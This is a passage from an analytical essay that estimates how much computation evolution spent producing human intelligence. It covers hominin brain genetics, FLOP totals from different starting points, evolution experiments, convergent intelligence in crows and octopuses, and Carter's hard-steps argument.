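The *NOTCH2NL* genes are partial copies of an older gene, *NOTCH2*. *Genetic diversity and regulatory features of human-specific NOTCH2NL duplications* (Real, Hebbar and colleagues, 2026) dates the copies that make a protein to between 2.2 and 3.7 million years ago, around or shortly before the time hominin brains began to grow quickly. The protein keeps the cells that become neurons dividing for longer. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* reports that when researchers removed two of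 the genes from lab-grown human brain tissue, these cells turned into neurons too early. According to the same review, 72% of people missing a stretch of DNA in this region have unusually small heads, and 42% of those with an extra copy have unusually large ones. The stretch also contains other genes, so *NOTCH2NL* may not be the only cause.

The history of these genes suggests that the duplication was not especially unlikely. Real and colleagues found 26 such copies in other apes, and the chimpanzee and gorilla lines had duplicated the region separately. The human versions have a deletion of four DNA letters, an ordinary kind of mutation, and without it none of the ape copies seems to make a stable protein.

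Probably no single gene copy was indispensable, either. *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance* describes *NOTCH2NLB* and a neighboring gene as partners crucial to the expansion of the cortex. But only 46 of the 69 human genome copies that Real and colleagues examined contain *NOTCH2NLB*. The closely related *NOTCH2NLA* has overwritten it in the other 23.

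The 2024 review goes further and casts doubt on whether uniquely human genes were needed for most of the growth. A macaque's cortex has about 1.7 billion neurons, a chimpanzee's about 8 billion and a human's 16.3 billion. The chimpanzee has nearly five times as many as the macaque without any of the uniquely human genes, while the human has only about twice as many as the chimpanzee. Whatever enlarged the cortex in apes could have continued to enlarge it in hominins, with the new genes adding to the effect.

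### An easy last stage or a rare change?

The small genetic change has two possible explanations. The last stage may have been easy, because an ape's brain needed little more than enlargement, as Herculano-Houzel's view of the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain suggests. Or that stage may have depended on one rare change with a large effect.

The evidence on brain size suggests that the last stage was easy. Brains grew within species, far more slowly than selection could have driven, and the growth continued a trend that had already enlarged the brains of apes. Single-letter mutations were plentiful, and the duplication behind the best-studied new genes happened in several ape lines. If this is right, someone who already had the equivalent of an ape's brain could reach human intelligence with much less than 10^34 FLOP, because little of that computation went into finding anything.

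None of this evidence rules out a rare change in how the brain works. The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes how such a change might have happened. In its scenario, intelligence consists of two connected modules, an easy one that natural selection can improve step by step and a hard one that contains most of the complexity. Before the hard module existed, a crude substitute worked well enough for the easy module to develop. Then the hard module appeared by extraordinary luck, and selection went on improving the rest.

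The number of hominins limits how complex a module could plausibly arise this way. If a module required ten particular letters to change at once, the chance per birth would be about 10^-78. With 2 × 10^10 births, only about one planet in 10^67 would get it in the same amount of time. Because of the observation selection effect, this improbability alone doesn't refute the idea. But a module that contains most of the complexity of intelligence would surely need more than ten letters, and no known human gene looks like the product of so many simultaneous changes.

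Slides by Carl Shulman, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), add the possibility that the luck came much earlier. Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved intelligence from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. Human intelligence might be easy to reach from that ancestor, or it might be a hard step from the level of a chimpanzee or a crow. The third possibility is that the ancestor happened to have a nervous system that evolution could keep extending. The last stage would then have been easy, but only because hominins inherited a lucky design.

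The size of a change's effect also doesn't show how much search was needed to find it. If a slightly larger or differently wired brain made language possible, people could accumulate knowledge over generations, and a modest genetic change that wasn't improbable would have an enormous effect. But if the change was a hard step, 10^34 FLOP is too low even for the last stage, because it leaves out all the planets where apes evolved but human-level intelligence didn't.

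## Why the four totals differ

The total since the first neurons is about ten million times the hominin total but covers only about a hundred times as many years, so most of the difference comes from which animals each count includes.

| Starting point | Animals counted | Seconds elapsed | Alive at one time | FLOP/s per brain | Total FLOP | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neurons | All animals, with nematodes standing for the rest | 10^16 | 10^21 | 10^4 | 10^41 | 10^41 to 2 × 10^44 |
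| First vertebrates | All vertebrates, nearly all of them fish | 1.1 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^9 | 10^42 | 2 × 10^40 to 2 × 10^43 |
| First primates | All primates | 2 × 10^15 | 10^9 | 10^13 | 2 × 10^37 | 2 × 10^35 to 2 × 10^39 |
| Hominins | Only populations that humans descend from | 2 × 10^14 | 10^5 | 5 × 10^14 | 10^34 | 6 × 10^33 to 10^36 |

The ranges in the first two rows come mainly from uncertainty about how much computation a neuron does. The primate range also depends on the size of the population, and the hominin range also depends on the population and the exact starting date. The first range leaves out Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed neuron models, which would raise the totals in every row.

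The figure for a fish brain is halfway, in orders of magnitude, between estimates based on the worm's rate per neuron and the human rate. With that figure, the vertebrate total is ten times Cotra's total, which is for all animals but leaves out fish.

### Time, numbers and brain speed

Since the formula multiplies its three factors, their changes in orders of magnitude add up:

| Change of starting point | Time | Number of animals | Computation per brain | Total |
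|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neurons to first vertebrates | 0 | −4.6 | +5.5 | +0.9 |
| First vertebrates to first primates | −0.7 | −7.4 | +3.5 | −4.6 |
| First primates to hominins | −1.0 | −4.0 | +1.7 | −3.3 |
| **First neurons to hominins** | **−1.7** | **−16.0** | **+10.7** | **−7.0** |

Without Cotra's rounding of the 600 million years, the drop in time is 2.0 orders of magnitude instead of 1.7.

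The differences in the number of animals and the computation per brain mostly cancel, because small animals are numerous and have small brains. Cotra's worms together perform 10^25 FLOP per second and the hominins 5 × 10^19, a difference of 5.3 orders of magnitude. How much each factor contributes to that difference depends on which animal represents the early period. If a small fish represented it, the number of animals would fall by 11 orders of magnitude between the early period and the hominins, and the computation per brain would rise by 5.

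Changing the date without changing the animals shows how little the date does. If Cotra's worms count only from the split between humans and chimpanzees, the total is

10^25 FLOP/s × 2 × 10^14 seconds = 2 × 10^39 FLOP

This is a fiftieth of her 10^41, but still 200,000 times the hominin total for the same six million years. The hominin total is smaller entirely because it doesn't count the worms.

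The number of animals is also the factor least related to how hard intelligence is to find. As Cotra points out, population size depends on how many animals a habitat can support, and nothing adjusted it to make the search efficient.

### Do animals outside the human line count?

The main reason to leave ants out is that animals of different species rarely exchange genes. A useful mutation in an ant never reached a human ancestor, so our brains would have evolved the same way without it.

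Even a strict lineage count has to include everyone in the ancestral populations, including hominins who died childless. Their genes didn't reach us, but they competed for food and mates with the hominins who did leave descendants. Selection works through differences in success between members of the same population, so their failures helped determine which variants spread.

An experiment with computer programs shows how much a count would miss if it followed only the direct ancestors. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. The first programs could only copy themselves. A program that evolved one of nine logic functions ran faster, and the hardest function, EQU, which checks whether two 32-bit strings match at each position, earned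 the largest reward. The team ran 50 separate populations of 3,600 programs each, and 23 populations evolved EQU.

In the population that the team studied most closely, the line leading to the first program with EQU had 111 steps at which an offspring differed from its parent. On average, about 12 million different programs appeared in each population. Nobody could have picked out the 111 steps in advance, because some of them looked like failures. One mutation destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever carried it, but the next mutation in that line produced EQU. When the team reversed the harmful mutation, EQU stopped working.

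The 50 populations never exchanged programs, so in this respect they resemble separate species. The 27 that failed contributed nothing to the 23 that succeeded. Someone planning to repeat the experiment would still have to budget for failures, because there is no way to know which populations will succeed:

expected cost of one success = cost of one lineage ÷ chance that a lineage succeeds

For EQU, dividing 12.2 million programs by the success rate of 23/50 gives about 27 million. This is somewhat too high, because the populations kept running after they had evolved EQU. Including the failed populations roughly doubles the number of programs, since nearly half of the populations succeeded. If only one in a million had succeeded, including the failures would multiply the number by a million.

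The case for counting other animals is strongest if each of their lineages also had a small chance of evolving intelligence like ours. In that case, counting only the human line leaves out the lineages that failed and underestimates the size of the search.

However, parallel attempts are an inefficient way to search. Ahuja and Schmidt quote the AI researcher John Schulman's remark that running N separate computations and choosing one is much less useful than running a single computation N times as long. Suppose intelligence requires two rare events, one after the other. Doubling the number of lineages doubles the chance that one of them succeeds, but doubling the time available to a single lineage quadruples its chance, because each event has twice as long to happen. A million lineages would then have about the same chance as one lineage with a thousand times as long, so an engineer who could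 run that one lineage would need only a thousandth of the computation.

Other animals also shaped the world in which our ancestors competed. Ahuja and Schmidt note that species which never became intelligent may have greatly influenced human evolution, and they give microorganisms as an example. But microorganisms have no neurons, so they add nothing to any of the four totals. A species' influence on our ancestors has little to do with how many FLOP its brains performed. A simulation could represent worms with a rule for how they enrich the soil or feed other animals, without simulating each worm's neurons.

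Predators and rivals are harder to replace with a rule, because they adapt. In the discussion of Sempere's *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, one commenter argued that a world filled with copies of the evolving animal would be much simpler than a real world, where many species evolve in response to one another. Another doubted that the worms matter much and would give detailed surroundings only to human-sized creatures. These views are compatible, because a rerun might need a hundred species of predators, prey and rivals with evolving brains alongside each human ancestor, but still use a rule for the worms in the soil. If each of those species did as much computation as the ancestors, the lineage count would rise about a hundredfold.

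### Following only the human line

A lineage count from the first neurons to today has to use different animals for different periods. The table below gives a new calculation in six stages. The brains of early ancestors are unknown, so living animals stand in for them: a nematode for the first stage, a zebrafish for the fish, a small lizard for the early land vertebrates, a mouse for the early mammals and a small monkey for the primates. *How many neurons are there?* assigns the lizard about 11 million neurons. The calculation applies the human rate of 10,000 FLOP/s per neuron to all the vertebrates.

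| Stage | Millions of years ago | FLOP/s per brain | Total FLOP if 10^5 were always alive | Assumed population | Total FLOP with that population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm-like ancestors | 600 to 520 | 10^4 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^34 |
| Fish | 520 to 375 | 5 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^31 | 10^9 | 2 × 10^35 |
| Early land vertebrates | 375 to 200 | 1.1 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^31 | 10^8 | 6 × 10^34 |
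| Early mammals | 200 to 66 | 7 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^32 | 2 × 10^7 | 6 × 10^34 |
| Primates | 66 to 6.3 | 10^13 | 2 × 10^33 | 10^6 | 2 × 10^34 |
| Hominins | 6.3 to the present | 5 × 10^14 | 10^34 | 10^5 | 10^34 |
| **Whole line** | | | **1.2 × 10^34** | | **4 × 10^35** |

Only the hominin population has genetic evidence behind it. The others are assumptions about how many animals belonged to one ancestral species at a time, and they come from dividing modern populations by rough numbers of species:

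- **Worms:** 10^21 nematodes in perhaps a million species.
- **Fish:** Ray's 1.85 × 10^13 fish of the kinds that people catch, in perhaps ten thousand species.
- **Land vertebrates:** between 10^11 and 10^14 living reptiles, in about ten thousand species. The table uses a figure toward the low end.
- **Mammals:** about 90 billion wild land mammals in the 4,805 species that Greenspoon and colleagues covered.
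- **Primates:** up to a billion animals in several hundred species.

If the population had always been 10^5, the hominins would account for more than 80% of the computation because of their large brains. Starting at the first neurons instead of the hominins would then add only 23%.

But small animals usually have larger populations, and the early stages lasted much longer. A hominin brain performs 10,000 times as much computation as a zebrafish's, while the fish stage lasted 23 times as long as the hominin one. Our fish ancestors would have matched the entire hominin total with a population of only 40 million. With a billion, they would account for more than half of the computation in the whole line, so the late brains probably don't dominate a lineage count.

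An earlier start still adds far less than it does when all animals count. With the assumed populations, it multiplies the total by 40, whereas going from the hominins back to Cotra's worms multiplies it by ten million. If neurons in fish and early land vertebrates ran at the worm's rate instead of the human one, the whole line would come to about 10^35 FLOP, ten times the hominin total.

The assumed fish population matters most. If the ancestral species had a trillion members, as some of today's most abundant deep-sea fish probably do, the total would be 2 × 10^38, still only about a four-hundredth of Cotra's figure. The ancestral populations could also have been much smaller than the table assumes, because a new species often descends from only part of an older one.

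The lineage count also shows what chance of success would justify Cotra's total. Dividing the two totals for the whole line by 10^41 gives chances of about one in eight million and one in 250,000. Her figure is about the right expected amount of computation if a lineage that begins with the first neurons has a chance between those two of reaching human intelligence. It is too high if the chance was much greater, and too low if the chance was so small that most planets with animals never produce intelligence.

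### Counting trials instead of computation

The early animals matter much more if each individual counts once, regardless of brain size. At one generation a year, Cotra's 10^21 nematodes add up to 6 × 10^29 individuals over 600 million years, close to the bottom of Baum's range for all the creatures that have ever lived. There have been only about 2 × 10^10 hominins since the split. Starting the count with the hominins instead of the first neurons therefore lowers the total by more than 19 orders of magnitude instead of seven, because the hominins' larger brains no longer make up for their smaller numbers.

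Even within the human line, the first stage, made up of worms, contains more than a trillion times as many individuals as the hominin stage. This assumes 10^15 worms alive at a time and one generation a year, which gives 8 × 10^22 individuals. If only 10^5 worms had been alive at a time, the first stage would still contain over 300 times as many individuals as the hominin stage, because it lasted longer and its generations were shorter.

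An early start adds little or a great deal to the total, depending on which part of the search was most demanding. If it was letting a brain develop and learn before selection acts on it, FLOP are the better measure, and most of the FLOP within our own line came after the worms. If it was finding rare mutations, the number of individuals matters more, and far more mutations arose among the worms than among the hominins.

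The number of trials can also mislead. In experiments by Lenski and colleagues, success depended more on which functions selection rewarded along the way than on how many programs were tested. They ran another 50 populations in which EQU earned a reward but the eight simpler functions did not. These populations tested more programs than the first 50, about 21.5 million each, yet none evolved EQU, because selection did not preserve the parts from which it could be built. Removing the reward for only one or two of the simpler functions made little difference, and 34% of those populations still evolved EQU.

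This weakens the case for counting worms by either measure. Selection may favor soil nematodes that find food and resist parasites without ever favoring a step toward a larger brain. The nematodes' trials would then resemble those of the populations that never evolved EQU. The worm-like ancestors of vertebrates are different, because some traits that selection favored in them became part of later brains.

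### The search that remains

The four totals measure different spans of evolution, because each starts from a different animal. The hominin total therefore can't be used to refute Cotra's figure, which also covers the evolution of the ape. Someone who could already build the equivalent of an ape's brain would have no reason to repeat the evolution of worms, while someone who had only a random net of neurons would have to start earlier than the hominins.

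How much a starting design reduces the total depends on which organisms are counted. In the comparison between Cotra's worms and the hominins, starting with an ape's brain removes all but a ten-millionth of the total. In the lineage count, it removes 97% with the assumed populations, but only about 19% if the population was always 10^5. In that case, most of the total would come from the final six million years.

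Ahuja and Schmidt report Ege Erdil's view that all the abilities relevant to general intelligence developed within the last ten million years, since our line split from the gorillas'. Starting the hominin count at that date would raise the total by less than half, if the population was about the same size. But Erdil's claim is about when the abilities appeared, and it doesn't imply that evolution could have produced them in ten million years from a fish, or from a mammal without a primate's cortex.

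Bacteria provide a direct test of how the starting design affects the remaining search. Richard Lenski began a long experiment with twelve populations of *E. coli*, which lived on a little glucose in a liquid that also contained plenty of citrate they couldn't use. One population evolved a way to use the citrate after 31,500 generations, but none of the others had done so after 30 years.

Researchers then restarted evolution from bacteria saved from earlier generations of the successful population. None from before generation 20,000 evolved the ability again. Some of the later ones did, and those from near the original breakthrough did so more often, although success was still rare. The same kind of search was thus more likely to succeed when it started from a later design.

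A later start is not always better. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018), Leon, D'Alton and colleagues inserted the first genetic change needed for using citrate into bacteria from different points in the population's history. The change raised fitness by about 1% in the original ancestor, near the smallest difference the test could detect. It lowered fitness in 11 of 23 later strains, by more than 20% in five of them, because the bacteria had become better at living on glucose in ways that made citrate a worse option. The change became useful again only after further mutations.

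Leon and colleagues also found a reason why the ancestor's small advantage had not led to citrate use. Early in the experiment, other mutations improved growth on glucose by much more, so faster-growing rivals would have outcompeted any bacteria that began to use citrate. The first step toward using citrate had a chance of spreading only once the general pace of improvement slowed.

The FLOP formula can't represent any of this. Moving the starting point later always lowers its total, because the formula subtracts the computation that came before. But the remaining search can grow if evolution has meanwhile adapted the animal to a way of life that leads away from intelligence. Luck can also shrink it. If our flatworm-like ancestor was lucky in its nervous system, as the MIRI slides suggest it may have been, a rerun from an average worm could need far more than 10^41 FLOP, even though a rerun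 from that ancestor would not.

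## What repeated evolution of intelligence shows about the hard steps

Because of the observation selection effect, we cannot tell from our own ancestry how improbable its steps were, but our existence did not require the same abilities to appear in octopuses or crows. If those abilities evolved independently in these animals, the steps that led to them were probably not very improbable.

Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with sonar. Humans would exist even if no animal had ever evolved sonar, so finding it on Earth is good evidence that it isn't terribly hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom give an example in which sonar exists on either 1% or 100% of the planets that have observers, and both possibilities seem equally likely at first. Finding sonar on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as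 the first. A crow's intelligence allows the same kind of inference, but human-level intelligence does not, at least on one of the two leading theories of observer selection.

Repeated evolution of intelligence can rule out an improbable step in one stretch of evolutionary history without showing that there was none elsewhere. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance to each of four possibilities: the improbable step was the evolution of the first neurons, it came between simple nervous systems and brains like a crow's, it came between those brains and ours, or there wasn't one. If evidence from other animals rules out the second possibility, the other three rise to a third each, and the chance of an improbable step somewhere falls only from 75% to 67%.

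### Octopuses, crows and elephants

| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | What evolved separately |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | at least 560 million years ago | Everything beyond a very simple nervous system |
| Crows | about 300 million years ago | Whatever the brains of early land vertebrates lacked |
| Elephants | about 100 million years ago | Whatever the brains of early mammals lacked |

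The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal whose descendants also include nematodes and earthworms. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. Shulman and Bostrom cite evidence that octopuses remember, communicate visually and use tools. A 2009 study they cite describes octopuses that carry coconut shell halves across the seabed and later shelter in them.

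In the best-known crow experiment, an untrained bird named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Her hook is weaker evidence of insight than it first seemed, because researchers reported in 2016 that wild-caught crows of her species also bend the twigs they use as tools. It still shows skilled toolmaking in an animal with a very small brain. In the wild, crows make tools from sticks and leaves to hunt insects, pass on patterns of tool use, and deceive other birds to protect their hidden food. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review, rates the abilities of crows and parrots, with brains of 1 to 25 grams, as on par with those of chimpanzees, with brains of about 400 grams.

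Elephants use tools, have some sense of number, seem to show empathy and can recognize themselves in a mirror. A 2009 review that Shulman and Bostrom cite concluded from these abilities that elephants are comparable to the non-human great apes. Such comparisons depend on which tasks researchers choose, and an animal can match apes on several tasks without matching them in general.

### Did birds and mammals inherit the same circuits?

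Octopuses clearly evolved intelligence independently of vertebrates, since the tiny worm that was their common ancestor can't have had much intelligence to pass on. It is less clear whether birds evolved it independently of mammals. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence evolved at least twice in vertebrate animals* (2025), the two groups may have inherited complex circuits from a lizardlike ancestor that lived 320 million years ago, or each may have evolved them separately. If they inherited the circuits, crows would be little evidence of how hard those circuits were to evolve.

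These circuits are in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain. Input neurons receive signals from the thalamus, integrator neurons combine them, and output neurons send the result to other parts of the brain. The three groups of neurons are arranged in layers of the neocortex in mammals and in separate clusters in birds.

Some earlier evidence favored a shared origin. In *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, Suzuki and Hirata (2014) built on their finding that the chicken pallium contains types of neurons that express counterparts of genes typical of particular neocortex layers. In February 2025, *Science* published three studies that compared the cells in much more detail.

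Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, studied how the circuits form in the embryo. They injected chick embryos, some on day 4 and others on day 6 or 8, with a substance that dividing cells build into their DNA. It marks the neurons born around the time of injection, so they could work out the order in which the stations form. They did the same with geckos and compared both animals with mice.

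In the mouse neocortex, output neurons form early and the last neurons to form become integrators. In the chick's main visual circuit, the input neurons form first, and the last neurons to form in that region don't join the circuit. In a second bird circuit, in the hyperpallium, neurons that form on the same day end up in all three stations. Geckos have one circuit that forms in roughly the mammalian order and another that forms in the same order as the chick's visual circuit. The gecko result is the weakest because it comes from only eight embryos and the team ran no statistical tests on it.

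The team then compared gene activity in early-born neurons, 3,123 from chicks and 3,634 from mice. Excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, formed six groups. In four of these, more than 85% of the cells came from one species. None of the four groups of inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, had such a large share from one species. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have kept similar inhibitory neurons while their excitatory neurons diverged.

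The team used a mathematical model to try to explain why different ways of building a circuit would lead to similar results. They simulated growing networks using the measured neuron birth times. The real orders of development in the chick and the mouse both scored near the maximum on a measure of network structure, while shuffled orders did not. The model connects neurons at random and isn't tested on any task, so it adds little to the evidence from the embryos.

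The study's main argument assumes that circuits inherited from a common ancestor would still develop in the same way. The cerebellum provides some support for this, since its circuits form in the same order across several of these animals. But Rueda-Alaña and colleagues accept that their methods can't rule out a shared origin, because the ancestor could have had the circuit and the way it develops could have changed in the descendants. They think separate origins are more likely, partly because nobody has found the three-station circuit in amphibians, and early reports of it in fish did not hold up.

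*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi et al., 2024), the preprint of the second *Science* study, mapped 91,829 cells from adult chickens and compared them with cells from mice, lizards and turtles. Nearly all the inhibitory cell types had a counterpart in the mouse. Many excitatory types in and around the hippocampus, a region important for memory, did too, but most excitatory types elsewhere had diverged.

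They also found that some neurons in two regions of the adult chicken's pallium are almost identical, even though the regions grow from different parts of the embryo. In a sample of 142,429 cells from developing chicks, the neurons in the two regions were still mostly of different types shortly before hatching. Cells with different origins can evidently become alike within a single brain, so a resemblance between adult bird and mammal neurons is weak evidence that birds and mammals inherited them from a common ancestor.

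This matters for the third study, which relies on such resemblances. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to identify a cell's type from stretches of DNA that control its genes. Networks trained on mice and humans could also classify chicken cells, which means much of this control has stayed the same for over 300 million years. Excitatory neurons had diverged more than other cells, but not completely. Those in the mesopallium, an area in the upper middle of the bird's forebrain, most resembled neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex.

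All three studies found such a match, so the mesopallium is the best candidate for something both birds and mammals inherited. It may also matter for intelligence. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL*, a 2026 study of bird vision, describes part of it as handling object recognition and the learning of complex categories. Birds may therefore have evolved most of their sensory circuits separately from mammals while using some inherited cell types for more demanding tasks.

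Biologists still disagree about how many basic divisions the brain's pallium has and which of them correspond across species, a long-standing debate described in *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* (2026). The argument that bird and mammal circuits come from different parts of the embryo depends on the answer, but the evidence about the order in which neurons form does not.

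The 2025 studies are also only indirect evidence about crows, because they were done on chickens and the three-station circuits process sensory information. According to *Conscious birds*, the layers and columns that make parts of a bird's brain look like a cortex occur only in sensory areas. Crows and parrots have many neurons in areas that combine information, and a region that works like our prefrontal cortex. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* classes both features as convergent. In any case, it seems very unlikely that a lizardlike ancestor had a crow's problem-solving ability, since most of its descendants would have had to lose that ability.

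In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, who worked on the embryo study, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats. Birds and bats evolved flight separately, but the wings of both evolved from forelimbs inherited from a common ancestor. The brain evidence fits the same pattern, with the inhibitory neurons as the inherited part.

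### What this does to each starting point

The octopus lineage split from ours before the first vertebrates evolved, the crow lineage before the first mammals, and the elephant lineage before the first primates. Each case therefore provides evidence about a different part of the human lineage.

**First neurons.** Octopuses and crows count against a very improbable step between simple nervous systems and brains capable of making or using tools. They also give a rough idea of what that stretch of evolution cost. Cotra's 10^41 FLOP covers all animals since the first neurons, and in that time at least two lineages that our existence did not depend on succeeded:

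10^41 FLOP ÷ 2 successes = 5 × 10^40 FLOP per success

With only two successes, the true average could easily be several times higher or lower. It is very unlikely to be a million times higher, because then even one success would have been extremely lucky. Any single lineage could still have been unlikely to succeed. If a million lineages each had a one-in-a-million chance, at least one would succeed 63% of the time. The estimate also assumes that neurons already exist. If neurons evolved only once, octopuses and crows both inherited them, so these animals can't show whether the origin of neurons was improbable.

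Crows and elephants inherited the basic plan of the vertebrate brain, so only octopuses provide evidence about whether that plan was the hard part of evolving intelligence. Octopuses learn and use tools without it, so it isn't necessary for those abilities, but it could still be necessary for human intelligence.

Crows and elephants make it hard to argue that the primate brain was the breakthrough, at least for abilities up to the level of an ape. Elephants belong to a group whose brains, like those of rodents, gain neurons less efficiently than primate brains do, so they apparently reached that level without the dense packing of neurons found in primates. Someone who starts the count at the first primates needs a different reason, such as a belief that only a primate brain could go further.

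**Hominins.** There is no second case of the step from an ape's brain to human-level ability. The closest is the Neanderthals, whose brains continued to evolve larger after their line split from ours. But they inherited most of the earlier growth from ancestors we share, so they are evidence only that the last few hundred thousand years of enlargement were repeatable. Any evidence that this step was easy has to come from within the human line.

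### How luck could still be hidden

An animal's intelligence can depend on methods that can't be extended to human-level thought. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with chess programs, which beat people at chess but are hard to adapt to anything else. If a crow's or an octopus's brain works this way, we can learn little from its evolution about how hard it was for human intelligence to evolve.

Nobody has seen the brain of a crow, octopus or elephant extended to human level, and good performance on animal tests can't show that it would be possible. This weakens the evidence for all the starting points, though less for elephants, which have the same kind of cortex as we do. The problem is more serious for octopuses, whose brains share almost nothing with ours beyond neurons. Crows are at least less specialized than a chess program, because they can use the same brain to make tools, hide food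 and mislead rivals. Their brains are small partly because they fly, so small size doesn't show that the design has reached its limit.

Another possibility is that the common ancestor already had something rare that made later intelligence possible. Shulman and Bostrom use eyes as an example. Eyes evolved in many lineages and differ greatly in structure, yet all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, such as *PAX6*. The common ancestor already had these. Counting the separate origins of eyes would miss any luck involved in getting the opsins.

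The inhibitory neurons could be the rare feature that explains intelligence in both birds and mammals. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues note that biologists have found similar neurons in turtles, lizards, amphibians and lampreys. These neurons can't also explain octopus intelligence unless their essential features go back to the wormlike ancestor that octopuses share with vertebrates. Any rare feature that explains all the cases must therefore be at least 560 million years old, and it can't be enough to produce intelligence by itself, because nematodes and earthworms descend from the same ancestor.

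Such a feature might also not matter to engineers. Cameras work without opsins, and a molecule that helps living neurons grow might have no counterpart in a computer. Shulman and Bostrom are more concerned about the neuron itself, because models that predict its behavior well may still leave out something important. They are less worried about luck in the Earth's geology or in avoiding large meteor impacts, since an AI designer is unlikely to face corresponding problems.

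The lack of a second human-level species may not show that the last step was hard, because, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, humans may have prevented one from evolving. Humans have caused mass extinctions, which they think include all the other hominins, and now occupy the niche of the dominant toolmaker. If the first technological species usually does this, most civilizations will not find another species as intelligent as themselves on their planet, even if that level of intelligence evolves easily.

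This is convincing for the period since humans spread around the world, but it can't explain why no crow, elephant or octopus reached human-level intelligence earlier. Suppose that ten lineages each had crow-like or ape-like abilities for ten million years before humans appeared. If the last step took an average of a million years per lineage, it should have happened about 100 times in that period. Since no second species appeared, the step probably wasn't that easy. But because of the observation selection effect, we can't tell whether it was moderately hard, with an average wait of 100 million years, or extraordinarily improbable, with an average wait of 100 trillion.

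## What the timing of evolution shows about the hard steps

The dates of events in Earth's history provide evidence separate from comparisons between animals, which can't show how improbable the step to human-level intelligence was. The dates limit how many hard steps there were and how many are likely to fall within the span that each estimate covers, but they show almost nothing about how hard each step was.

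### Carter's argument

The physicist Brandon Carter published the argument in 1983, and Shulman and Bostrom restate it with newer figures. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce intelligence on Earth, which will be habitable for about 5.5 billion years in all. Nobody knows how long evolution would need on average if a planet stayed habitable forever. Carter assumed that the pace of evolution does not depend on a star's lifetime. An average close to 5.5 billion years would then be a coincidence, so the average is probably either much shorter or much longer.

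If intelligence usually evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, most civilizations would arise early in their planet's history. We arose when nearly three quarters of Earth's habitable period had passed. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence takes much longer on average than a planet stays habitable, and so most habitable planets never produce it. The few that do must produce it while they are still habitable, however long it would normally take.

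Whether a step is hard depends on the time available as well as on the step. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) compares a step to rolling two sixes in a row, which is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen.

### Why hard steps look alike

The economist Robin Hanson explained the effect of a deadline with an example about picking locks, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has to open five locks in order by trying combinations at random. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but the person has only one hour, and we hear only about the people who succeed. A successful person might take 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks stand out, but the other three take about the same time, even though the last is a hundred times harder than the third. If a lock took a million years on average, it would still take only 0.2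 to 0.3 hours in the successful attempts.

The mathematics is short. Suppose that intelligence requires *n* hard steps in a fixed order, and that each has a small constant chance per year of happening once the previous one has happened. Call these yearly chances λ1 to λn. Because the steps are so unlikely, any set of dates in the right order is about as probable as any other. The number of such sets before time *t* grows as *t* to the power *n*, so the chance of finishing all the steps by then is

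P(*t*) ≈ λ1 × λ2 × … × λn × *t*^*n* / *n*!

With five hard steps, doubling the time makes success 32 times as likely. The difficulty of the steps affects only the product of the λs, which cancels if we consider only planets that succeed before their habitable time *T* runs out. The chance that such a planet finished all *n* hard steps by time *t* is (*t*/*T*)^*n*.

On successful planets, the hard steps are spread like *n* points chosen at random within the habitable period. On average, they divide that period into *n* + 1 equal parts, the last of which is the time left after the final step. Dividing the time evolution took by the time remaining therefore gives a rough estimate of *n*.

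In 1983 Carter thought that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, about 10 billion years. About half of that time had passed, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later climate models suggested that only about a billion habitable years remained, and in 2007 Carter raised the estimate to between four and eight steps. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) points out that a longer habitable future would mean proportionally fewer hard steps. If 1.9 billion years remain, the high end of recent estimates, Carter's lower figure of four would fall to about two (4 ÷ 1.9).

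The same formula rules out long chains of hard steps. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years remaining, only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. This is 0.8^7, since we have used about 80% of the available time. With a hundred hard steps, the chance would be 0.8^100, or about one in five billion. Luck could have helped evolution past a few hard steps, but it can't have sped up every stage.

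### Where five hard steps would fall

Suppose there were five hard steps, the last of them was human-level intelligence, and it happened 4 billion years after Earth became habitable. The other four then fall at random within those 4 billion years, and the chance that at least one of them falls within the last *s* years is

1 − (1 − *s* / 4 billion)^4

The table also gives the chances for three and eight hard steps.

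| Span | Starting point | If 3 hard steps | If 5 hard steps | If 8 hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 6 million years | Hominins | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Last 65 million years | First primates | 3% | 6% | 11% |
| Last 500 million years | First vertebrates | 23% | 41% | 61% |
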